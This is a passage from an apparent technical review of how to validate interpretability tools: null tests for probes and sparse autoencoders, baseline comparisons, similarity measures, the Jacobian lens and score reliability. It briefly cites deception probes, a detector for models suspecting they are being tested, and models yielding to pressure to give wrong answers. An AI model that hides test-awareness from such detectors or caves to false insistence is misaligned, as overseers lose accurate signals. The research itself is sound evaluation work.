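| Probe | Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with a small hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

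The linear probe and the first MLP are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP can also learn nearly any arbitrary assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer helped, but dropout, the usual remedy for an overly powerful probe, did not.

The last row combines two null tests. The untrained network is a recurrent network with random weights that runs on ELMo's word vectors, so it has learned nothing about context. Probes on this network and on ELMo's second layer have nearly the same accuracy, but their selectivity differs by almost 11 points. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer might seem to add nothing. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained network rely on word identity, while probes on the second layer have to use something else.

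Selectivity also has a flaw, which the table shows. If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorise, the same linear probe would score the same on all three sets of activations. It scores 71.2%, 65.2% and 75.7% because some activations make it easier to recover which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same problem with a method that extracts tags by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, making it the least selective of the methods compared. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite, and the paper questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own contribution.

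High selectivity is not enough to show that activations encode a property, though Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probes and interpret a high value that way. A Texas probe that really detects how common a city's name is would be highly selective, because it would do well on real labels and badly on random ones. The control task rules out memorised words as an explanation for the probe's accuracy, but not correlated properties. It is also uninformative if all the test cities are new to the probe, because no probe can predict random labels for cities it hasn't seen.

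A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can build a control to test for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, so position alone cannot explain their scores. Measured by area under the ROC curve, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1, the average margin was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

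### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs don't need labels, so their null test has to remove something else. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the language model's training. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

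- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that have the original matrix's mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained input and output embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step, which Pythia's developers had saved;
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

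In the control, "Dallas" has a different vector every time it occurs, so nothing in the activations can correspond to the text. The other random versions give "Dallas" the same starting vector each time.

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens and used exactly 32 latents at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents per SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe each one, and scored the descriptions with a method called fuzzing. Fuzzing marks certain tokens in each passage. In some passages the latent is active on the marked tokens, and in others it isn't. Given only the description and a marked passage, the Llama model has to judge whether the marks are correct. For a latent described as "Texan cities", it should accept a passage with "Austin" marked and reject one with "Friday" marked. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a correctly marked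 passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one.

In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Since the control scored low, the fuzzing test evidently isn't just too easy. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed with size. Reconstruction measures were also closer between the trained and random models than between either and the control. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results. On Pythia-1b, tiny SAEs that used only four latents at a time reconstructed the activations much worse, yet their auto-interpretability scores stayed about the same.

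The example latents suggest why the scores are high. One latent from a fully randomised model activates on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Another, from an untrained model, activates on "trainers", meaning either shoes or people. A latent that responds to a single token is easy to describe and predict, even though it needs no learned computation.

Heap and colleagues measured this with token entropy. For a latent's strongest examples, let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t:

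H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy is zero if all the activation is on one token, and 3 bits if the activation is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

Entropy alone doesn't measure meaning, because the noise control had the highest entropy of all. Its latents were spread over many unrelated tokens, and nobody could describe them. The trained Pythia-6.9b differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, meaning that they responded to varied tokens in a way that a description could capture. An average over all latents hides this group. Looking for latents that score high on both would still miss some learned features. For example, a latent that responds to "Paris" only when the text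 is about Texas depends on context but would have an entropy of zero.

### Where random models scored lower

Trained models had scored better than random ones in two earlier experiments. The first, from 2023, used a one-layer transformer and made the random version by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Only some of its auto-interpretability scores separated the two models, although Heap and colleagues cite it as a case where the scores did. A human rater preferred the trained model's latents, but the median automated score for predicting activations was higher for the random model, because many of its latents responded to a single token. Among the remaining latents, the trained model scored higher. It also scored higher when a language model judged which output tokens a latent would promote, with a median accuracy of 74%, compared with 50% (chance) for the random model.

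The output test works as a null test because a random network has no learned link between what activates a latent and what the latent promotes. Activation scores are less suitable because the input text alone can make a latent's activations predictable, even in a random network.

The second experiment used board games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on small transformers that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. The position of every piece is a known fact at each point in a game, although the list doesn't state it directly. For chess, they wrote down 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of twelve pieces on each of 64 squares. Their coverage score finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the results:

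coverage = average over properties of the best F1 score of any latent

F1 is high only if the latent is active in most positions that have the property and in few that don't. A second score uses latents that are at least 95% precise to reconstruct whole boards from games held out for testing. Heap and colleagues report that SAEs extracted this kind of structure considerably better from trained transformers than from random ones.

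Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast to the data. Words for rare concepts are themselves rare, so text already has a sparse structure that matches meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. That may be right, but the board-game study also changed the measure. A model must track later moves to represent whether a knight is still on f3, so a latent that detects only the current token will fail on this measure, yet it would get full marks on an auto-interpretability score. Because the data and the measure changed together, the comparison doesn't show which matters more. Running a known-facts score on random language models would help.

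### Good reconstruction with most features missing

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with a case where they knew every feature. They drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations by adding a few of them together:

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the truth. The researchers scored reconstruction by explained variance:

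explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − mean‖²

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Another check was whether each true feature had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) found almost no features but still explained about 67% of the variance, a respectable score. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, found 99.9% of them, so the features could be found.

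In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Those percentages count a feature that is active once in 300,000 inputs the same as one active once in 16. In this set-up, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds the most common 8% therefore captures much of a typical activation. But it would be a poor choice for finding a rare feature, such as one for a behaviour the model almost never shows, and explained variance would not reveal this.

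The features in this experiment were independent of each other, unlike real features. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, so the experiment is better evidence about explained variance than about which design to use.

### Partly random autoencoders

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues removed learning from the SAE and left the model alone. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions alongside the ordinary SAE:

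- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can turn only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, a random projection decides which inputs excite each latent. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

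The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

The researchers tested these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents in each. The auto-interpretability test used 100 passages per latent, half of which activated it. Sparse probing used only the latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as a profession or programming language. Causal editing moved latent values from one city's activation into another's. After Tokyo's values are moved into Paris's activation, for example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves other facts alone.

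The results for the BatchTopK design, with 160 latents active at a time, were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on auto-interpretability (0.87 for the soft-frozen baseline against 0.90 for the trained SAE), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each comparison uses the baseline that scored best on that measure, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three. The trained SAEs also scored higher by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, across two models and three layers.

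The editing score needs particular care because an edit that does nothing leaves every other fact intact, which is half of the task. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B collapsed, with zero explained variance and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained version scored 0.527, so on that model the score barely distinguishes a good SAE from a broken one. The gap is wider on Gemma's layer 12, where the frozen decoder scored 0.55, close to the floor, and the trained SAE scored 0.72.

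The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that performs comparably on editing, and it isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction learned in training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature, but 0.6 may be enough for editing.

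The paper's results at stricter limits fit this reading. As the limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the largest possible learned part shrinks from 0.6 to 0.44 and 0.31, and the editing score falls from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. With the directions frozen, the score drops to about 0.56. A small learned component therefore seems to account for much of the improvement over frozen directions.

The probing result is more damaging. Among 74,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test uses labelled examples to pick the best one. An SAE whose latents respond to random projections can therefore score 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

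### What a failed null test rules out

A score is evidence for a claim to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. In terms of odds:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score | features are real) / P(score | null)

Suppose that 80% of SAEs with real features score above 0.85 on auto-interpretability, and that 75% of null SAEs do too. Such a score then multiplies the odds that an SAE has real features by 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, which is hardly worth computing. The same score could still be useful against a different alternative, since it does separate SAEs on Pythia from SAEs on noise.

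A metric that can't show whether a tool works leaves the odds unchanged, and the tool may still work. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained transformers learn, and the trained models' high-entropy latents are a reason to think SAEs capture some of it. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

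Developers can no longer cite a high score alone as evidence for a new SAE design, however. If its latents score 0.90 and a design with nearly random directions scores 0.87, only the difference of 0.03 can count in its favour, and only if it persists across training runs. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design on the same data, with several random seeds, and reporting the gap separately for each score. One of their SAEs takes about 12 hours to train on a single high-end GPU, so the three baselines add about a day and a half of computing per seed.

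## Comparing a new measure with established probes and activation measures

A new measure can beat every null test and still add nothing to an older, cheaper one. Suppose someone builds a deception score from SAE latents when researchers already have a deception probe. A comparison can answer three questions, for which psychologists have standard names:

- Convergent validity: does the new score agree with other measures of deception?
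- Discriminant validity: does it differ from measures of other things, such as uncertainty or the length of an answer?
- Incremental validity: does it add information that the existing measures lack?

A near-copy of the old probe would agree with it almost perfectly and add nothing, so good convergent validity doesn't imply incremental validity. The last question comes down to a subtraction:

incremental validity = accuracy with old and new measures − accuracy with old measures alone

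(Applied to a human investigator with and without a tool, the same subtraction gives the tool's uplift.)

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two scores can agree because they measure the same property or because they use the same method. For example, two questionnaires on unrelated subjects will correlate if some people tick "agree" whatever the question. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed separating the two explanations by measuring at least two properties with at least two methods, then correlating every score with every other.

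In a hypothetical example, a researcher scores 300 answers from a language model for deception and for uncertainty, first with probes and then by asking an activation oracle for ratings.

| | Probe: deception | Probe: uncertainty | Oracle: deception | Oracle: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: deception | (0.90) | | | |
| Probe: uncertainty | 0.30 | (0.88) | | |
| Oracle: deception | **0.65** | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
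| Oracle: uncertainty | 0.15 | **0.60** | 0.35 | (0.86) |

The numbers in brackets are correlations between two runs of the same measure. The bold numbers are correlations between different methods of measuring the same property. Campbell and Fiske require the bold numbers to be well above zero and higher than the correlations between different properties, even when those properties are measured by the same method. Here the bold correlations of 0.65 and 0.60 exceed the correlations of 0.30 and 0.35 between different properties, so the scores seem to depend more on the property than on the method.

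Now suppose the results had been different:

| | Probe: deception | Probe: uncertainty | Oracle: deception | Oracle: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: deception | (0.90) | | | |
| Probe: uncertainty | 0.75 | (0.88) | | |
| Oracle: deception | **0.30** | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Oracle: uncertainty | 0.22 | **0.28** | 0.70 | (0.86) |

A colleague then trains a new deception probe on the same answers and reports that it correlates 0.80 with the old one. This is not strong support, because the table shows that the old deception probe also correlates 0.75 with a probe for uncertainty. The shared method could therefore explain nearly all of the agreement. If deceptive and uncertain answers in the training data both tended to be long, all three probes might be measuring length, even if their selectivity were high.

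The matrix only helps if the methods are really different. A probe and an oracle both take the same activations, so they could share an error. Automated descriptions of features have a similar problem, since one language model often writes the description and another grades it. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, WeightLens, that derives a feature's description from the network's weights, without a language model to write it. On features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, its descriptions matched or beat those from existing methods. This is better evidence than agreement between descriptions written by two language models, although a language model still did the grading.

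### The standard baselines

Anyone proposing a new measure should compare it with the simplest existing ones that do the same job. In the formulas below, x is an activation vector and w is a direction vector of the same dimension.

| Measure | How to compute it | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), with w and b chosen to make the true labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights | Yes |
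| Difference of class means | w = average x with the property − average x without it; the score is w·x | Yes |
| First principal component | Subtract the average activation, then find the unit vector w along which w·x varies most | No |
| Logit lens | Output matrix × normalised activation | No |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖) | No |

Difference of means, logistic regression and principal component analysis each produce a different direction. For example, an activation might have only two numbers, where the first is deception plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. Only the first number differs on average between deceptive and honest answers, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Logistic regression will learn weights close to (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. It classifies better, but its second weight has nothing to do with deception.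 A principal component might miss deception entirely, since the largest variation could be in the noise.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations, for instance from two networks or two layers. Each set is a matrix in which each row holds the activations for one input, after subtracting the average. CKA is high when pairs of inputs with similar activations in one set also have similar activations in the other. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) relates CKA to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in one set that correlate with directions in the other. CKA is similar but gives more weight to directions with high variance.

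Another baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which applies logistic regression to the word counts of each passage and doesn't use the network. If it does as well as a probe on activations, the probe's accuracy is no evidence about what the network computes.

### Matching the competitors

A comparison is fair only if both measures get the same training examples, activations from the same layer, equal tuning effort and the same held-out test. Tuning is the easiest to get wrong, because people spend longer on their own invention. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a new probe, all 80% accurate, on a test where chance shifts each score by about two points. The best of the ten will typically score around 83%. If an equally accurate older probe had only one try, the new one will seem better. To avoid this, researchers choose the version using separate validation data and use the test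 data only once.

The held-out examples should also differ from the training examples in the way that real use would. A deception probe trained and tested on role-play may do badly on real customer-service conversations, and the ranking of two probes can reverse between the two settings.

### Sparse autoencoder probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied these rules to SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe built on latents should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad labels than one built on raw activations. The researchers collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or an address is in Manhattan, and ran them on Gemma-2-9B.

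They tuned five ordinary methods with ten settings each: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small MLP. For the SAE probe, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

Their main test, the "quiver of arrows", measures incremental validity. For each task, they choose the method with the best validation score and record its score on the test data. They do this once with the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. If the SAE probes contribute anything, the average test score should rise.

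With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder, with as few as two training examples or with one class making up only 5% of the data. The procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 of these harder tasks, but the average still didn't meaningfully improve.

In two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression. They flipped up to half of the training labels in one condition and changed the test inputs in the other. The SAE probes did worse in both. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 (area under the ROC curve) on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it was not active on the French phrase. The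 latent's natural description, "mentions of living rooms", would not have revealed this.

Earlier work at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a small advantage on one data set. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce such a result. When both probes used only the last token of a passage, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of data sets. It won on 19.6% when it could take each latent's maximum over the whole passage while the ordinary probe was still limited to the last token. After the researchers added an ordinary probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7%.

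Two design choices may have biased the comparison in opposite directions. The researchers chose layer 20 because the ordinary methods did best there, which may have hurt the SAEs, but they chose which SAEs to use from average test scores, which may have helped the SAEs. Neither choice seems likely to have hidden a large advantage. The larger uncertainty is whether probing is a good test of SAEs. The researchers acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary of the model's features might improve probing only slightly, because logistic regression can already find any single direction given enough labels. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether SAEs help when nobody knows which concept to look for.

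Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, later ones probed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Chanin tested convergent validity by comparing how different quality scores ranked SAEs. For four SAEs that differed greatly, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. For variants of a single design, the average was 0.08, and the ranking from probing with one latent correlated negatively (−0.4) with the ranking from probing with ten. The scores may still measure the same thing, since noise will scramble any ranking of nearly equal SAEs. But researchers mostly use these scores to choose between similar SAEs, and that choice depends heavily on which score they use.

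### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods detect whether a passage expresses a concept and how well they make a model's answers express it. It tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts from published SAE labels for each layer. A language model wrote passages expressing each concept. Every trained method got the same 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. The detection test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

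For steering, the researchers added each method's direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

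| Method | Detection (area under ROC curve) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
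| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

The probe and the difference of means are equally good at detection, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. As in the two-number example above, some of the probe's weights may only cancel noise, and adding them to an activation pushes it in irrelevant directions. Good detection therefore doesn't show that a direction is the one the model uses.

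A bag-of-words baseline with no access to Gemma scored 0.914, only 0.028 below the best method. Wu and colleagues note that this baseline exploits statistical quirks of text written by language models. The detection results are still useful for comparing methods, but most of each score could come from the wording of the passages.

The SAE results also depend on both the latents and their labels. Choosing latents by their labels gives a detection score of 0.695, whereas choosing them with the training examples gives 0.917. Most of the shortfall in detection therefore came from bad labels, not missing latents. Choosing latents with the training examples did not improve steering.

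Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels can also fix steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each latent to the tag that best fitted the posts it was active on, dropped latents with little direct effect on the output, and kept the best 50 matches per site. On Gemma-2-9B, the latents for several sites steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, but overall the latents steered less well than prompting.

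This shows that some SAE latents steer well when they are labelled correctly, which AxBench might have led people to doubt. It is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts were different. Prompting scored higher on their simpler tags than on AxBench's concepts, and LoRA might have too. They also kept only the most promising latents, whereas AxBench used whatever concepts were on its list. They describe AxBench as using one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. A matched comparison would train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags.

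### Similarity measures that miss important changes

Similarity measures such as CKA don't predict labels, so it is less obvious how to check them. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) judges them by the behaviour of the networks they compare. A good measure should be sensitive, showing a large difference when two networks behave differently, and specific, not responding to changes that don't affect behaviour.

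One test deleted principal components from a network's activations, which removes information that a probe might need. Another compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A third checked whether the similarity measure tracked differences in how networks performed on data unlike their training data. CKA and CCA often did poorly, while a much older method, orthogonal Procrustes, did consistently well. This method rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared distances that remain.

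Their explanation for CKA's failures comes from its formula. If two sets of activations vary along the same directions, with strengths aᵢ in one and bᵢ in the other, the two measures reduce to:

Procrustes distance = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

CKA = Σ aᵢ²bᵢ² / √(Σ aᵢ⁴ · Σ bᵢ⁴)

The fourth powers make the strongest directions dominate CKA. In an invented example, a network has one direction of strength 10 and ten directions of strength 3. Deleting the ten weaker directions removes 90 of its 190 units of variance, or 47%, but CKA still gives a similarity of 10,000/√(10,810 × 10,000), or 0.96. The Procrustes distance is 90, which is large for activations of this size. CKA would stay this high even if the network needed the weaker directions to recognise rare cases.

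Two similarity measures can therefore agree closely overall and still differ in an important way. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares artificial networks with the human visual system. Across brain regions, CKA correlated 0.91 with representational similarity analysis, a standard method in neuroscience. Yet CKA gave higher scores to a later visual area and lower scores to early visual cortex, where the information is spread over many weaker directions. The two measures could therefore rank different regions as most similar to the network.

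### The Jacobian lens and its predecessor

The logit lens treats a middle-layer activation as though it were already in its final format. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct this assumption. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. They compute it by backpropagation for every layer and average it:

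J = average of ∂(final activation at t′) / ∂(activation at t), for t′ at or after t

lens(h) = softmax(output matrix × norm(J h))

The matrix J is an average over many token positions in a thousand passages of ordinary text. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one passage and leaves the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For a model with 2,560 numbers per activation, J has about 6.6 million entries per layer. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

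One of the two lenses is a special case of the other, so their results must agree in places. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the lenses are equivalent at the last layer, which explains some of the similarity in their results. Because of this equivalence, agreement at the last layer is not evidence for either lens.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt they had written, each with a known intermediate concept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out this concept, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. On a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" before that. The researchers counted how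 often the known concept appeared among each lens's top words at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and word associations, and substantial on the other four, which included poetry and the order of arithmetic operations.

On the multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction. This result makes it less likely that the Jacobian lens only finds words associated with the topic.

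The comparison came out the other way when the criterion was predicting the model's next word. The tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final prediction, was best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the Jacobian lens's poor score as a strength, since they want to see intermediate steps rather than the answer. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens shows "red" from early on without showing the planet. Their defence is convincing for that purpose, but the Jacobian lens would not help someone who wanted an early forecast of the model's output.

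Results from other researchers are more mixed. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions that required an unstated step, such as identifying Spain before naming the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. Three scripted agents then insisted on a wrong answer. Among models that gave in, Ni and Zou measured how often each lens still placed the unstated country or city in its top 100 words, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated country or city. They registered their hypotheses before running the tests.

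| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |

On a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens scored only 0.03. The results also depend heavily on the cut-off of 100 words. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without it, the logit lens did about as well as the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better on Gemma. For Qwen3.6-27B, they had picked layers where the Jacobian lens was ahead on separate development data, so that comparison tests only whether its lead holds under the social pressure. Gemma is a fairer test because they picked its layers without looking at the logit lens.

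A smaller study, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), counts the prompts, out of 25, on which each method reveals a word that the model suppressed. The Jacobian lens reveals the word on more prompts at every depth, but the gaps are small (14 to 12, 23 to 20, 25 to 21 and 17 to 15). With so few prompts, the lens's consistent lead is more informative than any one of these gaps.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) includes a check of discriminant validity. The test measures how often a lens ranks "dog" above "cat" on image patches showing a dog, then subtracts how often it does so on patches showing a cat. A lens that favours "dog" regardless of the animal would score zero. In the main model, the Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer onward, while the logit lens kept ranking "dog" above "cat" on cat patches until about layer 45. But on three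 Qwen models, the logit lens did better in late layers, so researchers can't assume that the Jacobian lens is a suitable replacement in every case.

The Jacobian lens also has a limit that comparing it with the logit lens would not reveal, because both share it. Barez and colleagues point out that both work with single tokens, so a concept without a one-token name may not show up in either. A detector built on the lens also depends on which words it counts. To detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds up the Jacobian lens's probabilities over fixed lists of words. If such a detector fails, the cause may be the word list rather than the lens.

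### When the old measure may be wrong

If a new measure agrees with an old one, both may have the same error. If they disagree, the new one may be worse, or it may detect something that the old one misses. The correlation between them can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers need a criterion independent of both measures.

One task in Kantamneni and colleagues shows how much depends on that criterion. It uses CoLA, a set of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE latent seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, but its activations often didn't match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences did look ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote. By that standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent clearly beat logistic regression, which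 had been trained on the faulty labels.

Although the new measure appears to have been right where the old standard was wrong, the latent and the logistic regression were about equally accurate over all the sentences, judged by the majority vote. If the latent did better on the mislabelled sentences, it must have done worse on the rest. The vote is also fallible. In an earlier check, native English speakers disagreed with 13% of CoLA's labels, about half the rate found by the language models, so some of the apparent labelling errors may be the language models' mistakes.

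## Repeatability and agreement with known synthetic features

On AxBench, the difference of means scored 0.942 at detecting concepts and the linear probe scored 0.940. The order might reverse with different test passages. To interpret a small gap between scores, a researcher needs to know how much each score varies across repeated measurements.

Psychologists divide a score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

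The true score is the average of endless repetitions, and the error is whatever made one particular run come out higher or lower. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up, and reliability is the share that comes from real differences:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose a score for SAEs has an error with a standard deviation of 0.009. In a varied group of SAEs, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, its reliability is 0.83. In a group of similar SAEs, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, its reliability is only 0.24. So a score that can separate good SAEs from bad ones can still be nearly useless for choosing between variants of one design.

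An SAE's score can vary for several reasons:

- The evaluation seed controls random choices during scoring, such as which latents to describe.
- The training seed sets the SAE's random starting weights.
- The checkpoint is the point in training at which the researcher saves the SAE.
- The data sample is the particular set of texts or tasks in the test.

Whether a source of variation counts as error depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two SAEs that already exist can ignore the training seed, but anyone claiming that one SAE design is better than another has to account for it, because the better-scoring SAE may just have had lucky starting weights.

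The term "true score" is misleading because a true score need not reflect what the measure is meant to capture. If the Texas probe actually detects how common a city's name is, it will do so every time, and its true score will include that error. Finding the error requires comparing the probe's results with known facts.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight measures of SAE quality into one suite and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. They required every metric to be "deterministic and reproducible". A fixed seed achieves this by making the same random choices each time, but it doesn't show how different the score would have been with another seed. Chanin, who is also an author of SAEBench, tested this in 2026 for six of its scores:

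- Sparse probing reports how accurately a probe on a few latents detects concepts such as professions, using five data sets.
- Sae-probes, a later addition, does the same for the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes the classifier more carefully.
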